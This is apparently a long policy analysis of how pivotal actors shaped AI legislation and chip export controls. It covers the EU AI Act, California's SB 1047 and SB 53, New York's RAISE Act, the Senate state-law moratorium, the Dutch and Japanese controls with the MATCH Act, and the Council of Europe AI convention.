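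Table.Media's *AI Act could fail in the Council* (2024) reported that by late January 2024 Germany's Social Democrats and Greens supported the AI Act, the Free Democrats did not, and other governments were waiting to see what Germany would do. France was looking for allies to reopen the rules on general-purpose models. France and Germany together had 34 per cent of the EU's population and would have needed only two more states, with just over 1 per cent between them, to block the Act. Without Germany, France and Italy had 28 per cent and would have needed at least two more states with over 7 per cent between them.

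Belgium, which held the Council's presidency, presented the final text on 24 January and refused significant changes because they might endanger the agreement with the Parliament. Bertuzzi describes the member states' choice as "take-it-or-leave-it", in effect a closed rule. Wissing was isolated in the coalition and dropped his objections on 30 January. Italy decided not to oppose the law, and France attached what it called strict conditions to its agreement. All 27 ambassadors voted in favour on 2 February.

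The text had few last-minute changes, according to a source cited in Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. Ersen, Rinke and Chambers (2024) report in *Germany to approve EU's planned AI act* that Wissing said he had won improvements for small and medium-sized businesses but gave no details. He may have meant provisions that were already in the December deal. France's conditions concerned how the EU would apply the law, including a later review of the threshold for systemic risk. Wissing likewise promised to use whatever leeway implementation allowed. Implementation did leave room for influence, since the Commission still had to issue about 20 pieces of secondary legislation, but nobody had to make concessions to France or Wissing to get the law passed.

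The Free Democrats had more success with another law in the same weeks. The EU had agreed in December on a directive that would make large companies check their suppliers for human rights abuses and environmental damage. Politico's *German liberal tail wags EU dog — again* (2024) reported that the party forced Germany to abstain. This time enough other governments also withheld their support, and the directive fell short of a majority on 28 February. The presidency then reopened the text. Among other changes, it raised the threshold for coverage from 500 employees to 1,000, and the member states approved the new version in March.

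Germany abstained again, but the presidency no longer needed its vote because the changes had won over other governments, most importantly Italy. The Free Democrats had helped to get the text reopened and softened, but other governments decided how much softening was needed.

### California: a veto and a second bill

A governor of California can sign or veto an ordinary bill but can't amend it. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom received SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. In August Wiener had dropped a proposed new regulator and limited the state's power to sue before any harm occurred, partly in response to Anthropic, a developer the bill would have covered. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, as did several Californian Democrats in Congress.

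Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The legislature could have overridden him with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it had not overridden any governor in more than 40 years. In his veto message he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that its rules did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He also asked a group of academics to advise on what California should do instead. Their June 2025 report put most weight on transparency, and also recommended incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluation.

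Wiener had meanwhile introduced a modest bill, SB 53, to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. In July 2025 he added disclosure rules based on the report. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10²⁶ training operations; most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
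| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; the developer publishes how it assesses and handles catastrophic risks |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reporting of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of training computation, 30 per cent for repeated violations | $1 million per violation |

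If Newsom had wanted what Wiener wanted, the provisions in the left-hand column would be law. Newsom can therefore be credited with, at most, the differences between the two columns. Others probably contributed to those differences, since the companies had also fought the ban, the audits and the liability. A July 2025 version of SB 53 still required outside audits from 2030. Wiener removed that requirement in September, and he may have done so to satisfy Newsom, the companies or wavering legislators.

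The move towards transparency is easier to trace, because Newsom chose the academics and Wiener wrote the new duties around their report. But SB 53 does not address the central objection in the veto message. It still covers only models above the same computation threshold, and its revenue test exempts small developers from most of the duties. Either the academics persuaded Newsom to drop his objection or it was never his main one. A pivotal actor's stated reasons are poor evidence of its acceptance range, much as models of veto threats predict.

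Wiener wrote both bills. Newsom influenced the second mostly by vetoing the first, which showed Wiener what the governor would not sign. That influence also depended on Wiener preferring a weaker law to none, since a sponsor who felt otherwise could have reintroduced the same bill every year and had it vetoed each time.

### New York: bargaining before the signature

New York's governor has more room to negotiate, through a custom called the chapter amendment. Each new law is a numbered chapter of that year's laws. The legislature usually passes most of its bills by June but sends them to the governor over the following months. If she dislikes part of a bill, her staff propose changes to its sponsors. Once they agree, she signs the original bill, and when the legislature returns in January, it passes a second bill amending the new chapter.

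Formally, the governor can only accept or reject the bill as passed, but in practice she can hold out for a different text. In the earlier example of a pivot at 30 and a proposer at 80, this moves the outcome some way from the offer of 60 towards the result she would get if she could make the last amendment. Once she signs, the original text is law until the legislature changes it, so if legislators broke their promise to do so, she would be left with the version she had objected to. They rarely break it, presumably because they will need her signature on many other bills.

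The RAISE Act passed in June 2025 by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million training frontier models, the most capable ones. These developers had to write and publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

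Governor Kathy Hochul waited until December to act on the bill. News outlets reported at the time that her first proposal replaced almost the whole text with the language of California's SB 53. The bill's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, negotiated with her, and she signed it later that month after they agreed on an amendment, which the legislature passed early in 2026.

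The amended law follows SB 53 on most points. It applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and no longer forbids the release of a dangerous model. The highest fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline, compared with California's ordinary 15 days, and obtained a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

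Hochul had a larger effect on this text than any other pivotal actor in these episodes had on theirs. California had just enacted a law she could use as an alternative, so Newsom's 2024 veto helped shape New York's law too. The legislators also had some leverage because both chambers had passed the bill by more than the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, although New York's legislature very rarely tries to do so.

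Here too, companies wanted what the governor wanted. Industry groups had asked her to weaken or veto the bill. A political fund backed by OpenAI's president and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had announced a campaign against Bores, who was running for Congress. A week before she signed, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave her another reason to prefer a text that another state already had. No published draft shows which of these influenced her most.

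### Senator Blackburn and the moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, but a budget bill can pass with a simple majority, though only if its provisions concern the budget. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of receiving federal broadband money. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the rules but has no vote, accepted a version that called the ban a "temporary pause", according to Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025). Cruz later applied the condition to a new $500 million fund instead of a $42 billion one, Insurance Journal (2025) reported, but opponents argued that the wording still endangered the larger fund.

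Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's ELVIS Act, which lets musicians sue over AI imitations of their voices, and state laws on children's safety online. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a new text that shortened the pause to five years and exempted these kinds of law, provided they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

The shorter pause was a real concession, but the exemptions may have been worth nothing. Arnold and Bullock (2025) compared the two versions in *The AI Moratorium* and concluded that the condition probably applied to everything on the list. The ELVIS Act, for example, is aimed almost entirely at AI, so its burden on AI is hard to call proportionate. Arnold and Bullock thought the condition might also remove protection from general laws that the earlier text had spared. A supporter of the pause rejected that reading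 in the R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, but said the exemptions essentially clarified what was already true. Blackburn gained little from the exemptions on either account. She had helped write the text while it was still open to changes, but seems to have misjudged what her own clause would do.

Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support for the compromise on a state AI law moratorium within a day, saying that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, then proposed an amendment to remove the moratorium. Its operative text in the US Senate document is "Strike section 40012". The amendment passed by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, with Cruz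 voting for it and only Thom Tillis against.

That margin is weak evidence of whether Blackburn was pivotal, because senators tend to abandon a provision once it is clearly lost. The expected count before the vote matters more. Republicans had 53 seats and Democrats 47, and an amendment fails on a tie, so if every Democrat voted to strike the section, they needed four Republicans. Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, counted four Republicans who had spoken against the provision from the start, including Blackburn. A reporter quoted in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* counted three likely to vote against it that night. By the first count, her vote was decisive. By the second, the amendment would have failed on a tie, and one more Republican vote would have passed it.

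Blackburn also had leverage through her vote on the whole budget bill. It passed 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie, so any Republican who voted for it could have stopped it by voting no. But 49 others had the same leverage, and nothing suggests that Blackburn was ready to block her party's main bill over AI.

Others think the outside campaign decided the outcome. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had opposed the moratorium, and AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) describes weeks of pressure from conservative activists that wore down support before the vote. The two explanations are compatible. The campaign made Blackburn's compromise hard to defend and put other Republican votes in doubt, and her withdrawal gave those senators an opportunity to drop their support. The provision might therefore have failed even without her.

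### Federal pre-emption after the midterm elections

Supporters of the moratorium kept trying to limit state AI laws. Trump's December 2025 order created a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and in 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would displace many of them. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a framework in the House that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years, meaning that federal law would override state law on the same subject (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

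The elections of November 2026 changed whose consent such a law needs. From January 2027, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to their 44, according to the 1 December count in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump keeps his veto, and most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate.

| To pass | Votes needed from the other party |
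|---|---|
| A Republican bill on pre-emption | At least 45 Democrats in the House and 16 in the Senate |
| A Democratic bill, if Trump signs it | 4 Republicans in the Senate |
| A Democratic bill over Trump's veto | 31 Republicans in the House (if all 435 members vote) and 11 in the Senate |

No single senator is likely to be in the position Blackburn was in in July 2025. A Democratic bill can now hardly become law without the president's consent, while Democrats can stop pre-emption by not scheduling a vote on it. In Coleman's terms, both sides have the power to prevent action but not the power to initiate it.

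A deal is still conceivable, since one side wants pre-emption and the other wants federal safety rules. But the proposed text has been moving away from one. Lau and colleagues cite a report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced models that she had drafted with Obernolte, so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. They suit the new majority, but the bill would also need the support of the four Republican senators and the president, and it isn't clear that the changes suit them.

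If Congress does nothing, state laws remain in force, and National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects those of California, New York and a few other states to keep setting the standard for companies. The status quo therefore consists partly of the texts that Newsom and Hochul insisted on. It is not entirely secure, because the election doesn't rescind the president's order or disband the task force, as Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) points out. If the task force persuaded courts to strike down the main state laws, Democrats would lose more by refusing a federal compromise, so they would accept a wider range of terms.

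### Does it matter when the pivot acts?

One simple account is that a pivotal actor shapes a law's design only if it acts before the text is settled or can get the text reopened. The AI Act is the best evidence for this. France and Germany wanted much the same thing in November 2023 and January 2024, under the same voting rule, but got part of it in November and almost nothing in January. The comparison is imperfect because by January Germany's government was openly divided and Italy had lost interest.

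The account fits California and New York less well. Both governors acted after the legislature's final vote, yet they changed the content of the law more than France, Germany and Italy did while the AI Act was still open. The account could still hold if the governors were able to reopen the text, but if the only evidence of that ability is that the text changed, no case could count against the account.

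A theory of pivotal actors is testable only if it identifies in advance who can reopen a text. New York governors customarily negotiate amendments before signing bills, so Hochul's influence was predictable. Newsom's influence was less predictable because it required a sponsor willing to return with a weaker bill after his veto. In Brussels, reopening the AI Act would have meant persuading the Parliament to negotiate again a few months before its own elections. The Parliament did so for the due diligence directive, but only after enough governments had withheld their votes. The Free Democrats' threat on the AI Act did not lead enough governments to do that.

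Blackburn's exemptions show that acting early isn't enough either. Cruz was listening to her and the text could still be changed, but she lacked either the time or the legal advice to get wording that did what she wanted.

Industry lobbying explains three of the episodes about as well as pivotal power does. In Brussels, Sacramento and Albany, the pivotal actor and the large developers both wanted lighter rules, so the final text can't show whose preferences shaped it. The Senate vote is more informative. Google and OpenAI had supported taking AI regulation away from the states, according to Insurance Journal (2025), but the senator whose vote was in doubt turned against the provision. The companies lost even though the White House and the committee's chairman were on their side.

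## Chip supply-chain states and AI export controls

The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea are pivotal because of their chip industries rather than a vote. AI companies can't train frontier models without chips that depend on firms in these states, and the United States can't keep such chips from China without the states' help. The Dutch and Japanese governments have been negotiating with Washington over export controls since 2019, and their case is the best evidence of what a state in this position can obtain.

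### Where AI chips come from

American firms such as Nvidia design most AI processors, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones designed outside China. TSMC prints the circuits with lithography machines, which project patterns of light onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). ASML also makes most of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

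Japan's Tokyo Electron supplies equipment for coating, etching and cleaning wafers, and Japanese chemical companies make most of the light-sensitive coatings. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor. Its three main makers are Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) cites a projection that South Korea would produce about 19 per cent of the world's semiconductors in 2025, including over 60 per cent of its memory.

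A large market share matters less if buyers can switch to other suppliers. Micron could replace some Korean memory, given a few years to build factories, and American companies compete with Tokyo Electron in etching and deposition (adding thin layers of material to the wafer). Only ASML sells EUV machines, but it needs mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and light sources from Cymer, a Californian company that it owns.

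### The Dutch and Japanese controls

In 2019 the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China under heavy American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch government was pivotal at that point because Washington couldn't block the sale itself. American export rules covered a foreign machine only if American parts made up enough of its value, and this one fell below the threshold. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan commentary, recounts that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo took the matter to the Dutch prime minister, and the export licence then lapsed.

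On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories. It had consulted its allies but acted alone. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this "a major diplomatic gamble". If Dutch and Japanese firms had kept selling, American toolmakers would have lost their Chinese customers while China lost much less.

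In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding with the United States that they would adopt export controls of their own. The three governments did not publish its terms. A month later the law firm Mayer Brown (2023) noted that Japan's economy ministry had made no official announcement. The Dutch government told its parliament on 8 March that it would require licences, and the requirement took effect on 1 September. Japan presented its rules on 31 March, and they took effect in July.

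That October, the United States claimed authority over exports to advanced Chinese factories of two older ASML models that the Dutch rules did not cover, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The claim now applied however small the American share of the machines' parts was. In September 2024 the Netherlands added both models to its own list, and licensing moved from Washington to The Hague. According to the Dutch trade publication Computable, ASML called this mainly an administrative change that would not affect its revenue. The Netherlands could now decide on each sale, but only because it had adopted a restriction that the United States had already imposed.

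In December 2024 the United States extended its export controls to many more foreign-made chipmaking tools. It exempted the Netherlands, Japan and about 30 other countries, but not South Korea or Taiwan. The same package restricted the sale of high-bandwidth memory to China, including Korean memory made with American technology. New Dutch export controls on some measuring and inspection equipment took effect in April 2025.

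The table compares the main American demands with what each state had adopted by late 2026.

| American rule or demand | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| No EUV machines for China | No sales since the 2019 block | Makes none |
| Controls on advanced DUV machines | Licence needed since September 2023; two older models added in 2024 | Licence needed since July 2023 |
| Controls on deposition, etching and inspection tools | Some deposition tools since 2023; some inspection tools since April 2025 | Covered by a list of 23 technologies since July 2023 |
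| Restrictions on named Chinese companies | List covers products, not buyers | No comparable list of buyers |
| China named as a country of concern | No | No |
| Refusal as the normal answer for advanced factories | Decides case by case | Ministry decides on applications |
| No servicing of restricted machines in advanced Chinese factories | Servicing still allowed | Servicing still allowed |

### What the suppliers kept

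CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* points out that the Dutch export control list covers only a small number of products. The Netherlands makes only a few kinds of advanced chipmaking tool, so a short list can still include the most important ones. Licensing and servicing decisions are better measures of influence than the length of the list. When the Dutch government extended its controls in 2024, it stressed that it would assess each application separately, "so this is not an export ban" (Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024)). If it had wanted what Washington wanted, it would presumably have refused most applications from advanced Chinese factories and stopped ASML from maintaining their machines.

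The gap between American and allied controls is widest in maintenance. American toolmakers are barred from servicing equipment in China's most advanced factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still do so, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The exemption is valuable because servicing can account for up to a quarter of a toolmaker's income.

Delay was valuable too. Japan's rules came nine months after the American ones and the Dutch rules almost eleven, and both still allowed the sale of many DUV machines. Chinese customers accounted for about 15 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 per cent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. It also cites an estimate that Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, so most of them arrived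 after the first Dutch controls took effect.

Chinese chipmakers use some of these machines to make AI processors by exposing each wafer several times. The method is expensive, and only about 40 per cent of the chips work, compared with the usual 80 per cent. Still, SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, makes Huawei's AI processors this way. The gaps that the Netherlands and Japan kept open in export controls therefore benefited China's AI industry as well as ASML.

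Some of the delay was the time it takes to write a law, and not every gap resulted from Dutch or Japanese influence. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, distinguish controls on listed items, particular buyers, particular uses and services, and compare the powers of the American and allied governments. A government may leave a service unrestricted because it has no legal power to restrict it, regardless of its preferences.

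### How American law reaches foreign machines

The United States has developed a way around a supplier's refusal. Its export rules cover goods on American soil and American-made goods anywhere. They can also cover foreign-made products that contain American parts. The foreign direct product rule covers even foreign-made products that contain no American parts and never pass through the United States, if American technology or software was used directly to make them or if they came from a factory whose main equipment was itself a product of American technology.

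In 2020 the United States used a version of the rule to cut Huawei off from chips made abroad. American design software and factory tools are so common that hardly any chipmaker could avoid the rule. A foreign company that ignores it risks fines and the loss of the American technology it depends on. ASML could hardly replace Cymer's light sources, so it has good reason to obey even if the Dutch government objects.

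The rule gives Washington a form of go-it-alone power. Before it applied to chipmaking tools, ASML's sales to China continued when the Netherlands refused to restrict them. Once it applies, the Netherlands may face the same restriction even if it refuses, and have no say over individual licences. Imposing the restriction itself then becomes the better choice for the Netherlands, as it did for the two older DUV models in 2024.

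Congress is now trying to turn this pressure into a deadline. The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would require allied suppliers to adopt controls equivalent to America's. The version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) works as follows:

1. American agencies identify the equipment that China can't replace and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips.
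2. They ask allied suppliers to stop selling that equipment to China, to refuse nearly all other exports to those factories, and to require licences for servicing.
3. After 240 days, they report to Congress which allies have complied. The Commerce Department can extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days.
4. If any ally has not complied, the department must apply American controls to that ally's exports. They can cover foreign products with any American content at all.

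The department may lift those controls once an ally adopts similar ones, but must restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has materially weakened its own controls. The original bill and the Senate's version set the deadline at 150 days.

Under the House text, allies may write their own rules as long as these have "the same practical effect" as the American ones. Allies can therefore influence whether the controls are adopted but have almost no influence over their design. The bill also requires the agencies to report what further incentives allies might need, which suggests that its drafters would rather win allies' consent than impose controls on them. Consent matters because Dutch customs officers and licensing staff can watch ASML's exports more closely than American officials can, and a government that resents a rule may not try hard to enforce it.

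The Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc (2026), *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies must agree on controls rather than have them imposed (dpa-AFX (2026), *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster*). In early December, congressional leaders nevertheless cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence act, which has passed every year for decades. They softened one provision, replacing a proposed ban on toolmakers servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get American permission (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

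That may be a concession to the Dutch and Japanese governments, to the toolmakers that lobbied alongside them, or to both. It concerns a detail, and the US government still makes the decision. The bill had not become law by 4 December, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise it with Donald Trump at the G20 summit in Miami ten days later.

### How a machine differs from a vote

A supplier of chipmaking machines keeps its leverage after a sale, unlike a legislator who has already voted for a bill, because customers need its help for as long as the machines run. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep staff at their customers' factories to calibrate machines and replace worn parts such as lasers. The Netherlands could therefore let ASML sell a machine and restrict its maintenance years later. The 2023 Dutch licensing order also allows the minister to withdraw a licence already granted,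 for reasons of foreign and security policy (Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023)).

The harm a servicing ban would do is uncertain. Without ASML's maintenance, the output of Chinese factories would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+, and some experts cited by ChinaTalk expect the machines to stop within a year. ChinaTalk itself doubts this, because most of the engineers who service the machines in China are Chinese and could work for another employer, and a Beijing company might supply the lasers. Nobody has yet tested a complete ban, so both predictions depend on assumptions about how well the engineers could improvise.

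A resource also loses value as customers find substitutes, while a vote keeps its value until the rules change. Chinese firms made less than a tenth of the chipmaking tools sold in China in 2021 and more than a quarter in 2026, according to an estimate by the broker Bernstein cited in the Hindustan Times article. Verdict's *ASML asserts compliance with China export controls on EUV machines* summarises a Reuters report that Chinese researchers had a prototype EUV machine by December 2025. A prototype is far from a machine that can run continuously in a factory, but every threat to cut off supply gives China more reason to fund the development, so a supplier loses some of its leverage by using it.

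Finally, a chip-producing state has less control over its resource than a party usually has over its legislators' votes, because the resource belongs to a company with interests of its own. ASML earned 19 per cent of its revenue from China in the first nine months of 2026. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2024 that it was "getting harder and harder" to argue that the American campaign was about national security (Evertiq's *China 'dissatisfied' with Dutch controls on ASML chipmaking tools*). The Dutch government can refuse ASML a licence, but that doesn't give it control over the company's American subsidiary or its suppliers abroad.

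Other governments can pressure ASML directly. The House bill would require the Commerce Department to write to the heads of foreign toolmakers about their legal obligations and the penalties for violating them. In 2026, China adopted decrees that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML may therefore have to break either American or Chinese rules, and the Dutch government can't protect it from either country's penalties.

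### The argument about swing states

Some middle powers may still have more influence than the Dutch case suggests. Tran examines South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states", which have advanced technology and no exclusive tie to either great power. She argues that because AI systems are hard to see inside, the United States and China may be unable to check each other's claims about their models and would have to rely on audits, certificates and disclosure rules. A state that both find credible could help design and run these procedures, and so gain influence it couldn't get by force.

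Only the Korean case depends mainly on the chip supply chain. More than half of South Korea's semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, but it relies on the United States for its security and much of its chipmaking equipment. Siding fully with either would be very damaging. Tran argues that South Korea gains by delaying the choice, because each great power fears driving it towards the other. Her main evidence is a set of American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep bringing American equipment into their Chinese factories without a licence for each shipment. The waivers gave the companies time to move investments and plan for stricter rules.

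The waivers show that Washington took Korean interests seriously, but they fall well short of influence over the design of the controls. They exempted two companies and left the rules unchanged for everyone else. They also depended on American discretion, and by mid-2025 the Trump administration was already signalling that it might revoke them. Tran sees another partial gain in South Korea's place in the top tier of the AI Diffusion Framework, a 2025 American plan for rationing chip exports. But Washington wrote those tiers, and it abandoned the framework in May 2025.

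Tran does not claim that a central position in a network leads directly to leverage, or that the three states planned their strategies in advance. She also says that swing states lack the power to impose rules on the whole system. Her paper thus supports the idea that such states can act as brokers, but it does not show that they could withhold chips until AI developers accepted safety rules.

### Could suppliers demand safety terms?

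The case for trying is that the legal tools already exist. Export licences can carry conditions, and the Dutch order lets the minister withdraw a licence when an exporter breaks them. A supplier state could in principle require that chips made with its machines go only to companies that test their models and report serious incidents. Because customers need parts and maintenance for years, the state could keep checking compliance. That would give it more leverage than Russia had over the Kyoto Protocol through a single ratification. IO+ reports that Dutch critics already accuse their government of giving in to pressure from Washington even though ASML is Europe's strongest source of geopolitical leverage.

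So far, the Netherlands and Japan have used their position to restrict exports less than the United States asked, which only required letting their companies keep selling. A supplier that wanted stricter safety rules than its customers did would have to interrupt existing sales and lose revenue before it gained anything. The same asymmetry appeared in the EU data, where a veto seemed to help mainly the governments that wanted less change.

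Retaliation is a further obstacle. The United States could deny ASML American components, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all depend on American military support. None of these suppliers could credibly threaten to stop supplying American AI developers. Several suppliers acting together would be harder to punish, but they would first have to agree on terms, and each would be tempted to sell while the others held back.

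Distance from AI developers in the supply chain is also a problem, at least for the Netherlands. ASML sells machines to TSMC, TSMC sells chips to Nvidia, and Nvidia sells processors to the cloud companies and developers that train models. A Dutch condition about testing would have to be passed on at each of these sales. Taiwan is one step closer to developers, but it also has the most to lose from a dispute with the United States.

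The legal basis might need to change too. According to Mayer Brown (2023), the Dutch government justified its 2023 order on the grounds that advanced chips can contribute to high-end weapons and weapons of mass destruction. That reasoning could extend to AI models that help people make such weapons, but it would be harder to apply to a general duty to test models or report incidents.

A modest condition on chip exports is more likely to succeed than an ambitious one. American developers could easily accept an incident-reporting rule, for example, because California already requires the largest of them to report incidents, so the rule would add little in the United States. It might add more in countries that buy advanced chips and have no such law, and the supplier would also have less reason to fear retaliation from those countries.

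### Controls on rivals and rules for safety

The existing controls are a poor model for such conditions because their main purpose is different. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act, it presented the bill as part of an effort to keep America ahead in the "AI Arms Race" (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026)). The Dutch government gave military reasons for its own rules. Both measures are meant to control who has advanced chips, and neither requires the holders to use them safely.

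Chip export controls differ from safety rules in what a buyer can do to satisfy them. A Chinese AI company can't get access to restricted chips by submitting its models to outside testing, because the controls don't depend on how careful the company is. Under a safety rule, it could gain access that way, and an American company that refused testing would lose access. The United States has also relaxed its chip controls for reasons unrelated to safety, letting Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

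Controls on rivals can still affect safety. They may keep some actors from getting dangerous capabilities, and they may slow Chinese developers enough to give American ones time for more testing. But the controls do not require American companies to use that time for testing, and China has less reason to discuss common limits with a government that is trying to hold back its industry. China's commerce ministry described the 2024 Dutch rules as the result of American coercion, which suggests that the Netherlands would have difficulty acting as a mediator.

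The two purposes overlap most in chip-tracking technology. The Chip Security Act, which Congress is considering together with the MATCH Act, would require exported AI chips to have a location tracker or some other means of detecting diversion to China. Inspectors could use similar records to check whether a company or state was complying with an agreed limit on training, but the records would also have to cover American data centres, and China would have to trust whoever kept them.

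## International AI safety agreements: who can block and who drafts

Governments have adopted one binding treaty on AI, and no single state can stop it from entering into force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024 and opened it to non-European countries (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024). Parties must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must assess and reduce the risks AI systems pose to them. The convention does not limit model capabilities or cover national defence, so it is an AI safety regime only in a loose sense.

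### A treaty without a pivot

The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026. According to Portfolio's Hungarian article *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* ("Easy to sign, harder to keep", 2026), the EU was still the only party to have ratified it in September.

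The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from members. EU governments have left it to the EU to join, so those three will probably have to come from the 19 members outside the EU. Albania, Andorra, Armenia and Iceland are among those that have signed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Andorra's ratification would count as much as Britain's, and 17 of the 19 would have to refuse to keep the total below three.

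No state can therefore ask for much in return for ratifying. Portfolio gives two reasons for the delay in ratification. Approval at home takes time, and once the convention is in force, a Conference of the Parties will start interpreting it and may develop shared expectations that governments would rather avoid. Governments that have signed already get credit for supporting the treaty. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis the article draws on, calls this "expressive hard law", meaning that the treaty is binding in form but so far mostly symbolic. A state that cares about the treaty's content may still be making a mistake by waiting, because the first parties will begin interpreting it.

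The United States had more influence over the convention's design than the ratification rule would suggest. It isn't a member of the Council of Europe, had no vote in the Committee of Ministers that adopted the text, and doesn't need to ratify for the treaty to take effect. But it was one of 11 non-member states that negotiated the treaty, and Euractiv reported in January 2023 that it had persuaded the other negotiators to draft in a group closed to campaigning organisations. Early drafts covered both public bodies and companies, but American negotiators wanted companies covered only where a party chose to include them. Several other governments reportedly agreed, while the European Commission wanted companies covered by default.

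The final text lies between these positions. Every party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must address the risks but may use "other appropriate measures" instead of the convention's principles and obligations. A party can't ignore private companies, as the American proposal would have allowed, but it can decide how much to require of them.

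If the United States had wanted what the Commission wanted, negotiators might well have dropped that choice from the text, though other governments would still have asked for it. The Europeans presumably gave way because most of the leading AI developers are American. The United States signed on the first day, under Joe Biden, but has not ratified. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported. The other governments changed the treaty to suit a country that may never join it, as happened with the Kyoto Protocol.

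### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have been discussing AI risks without publishing a draft agreement. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a safety channel in Washington later that week. They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

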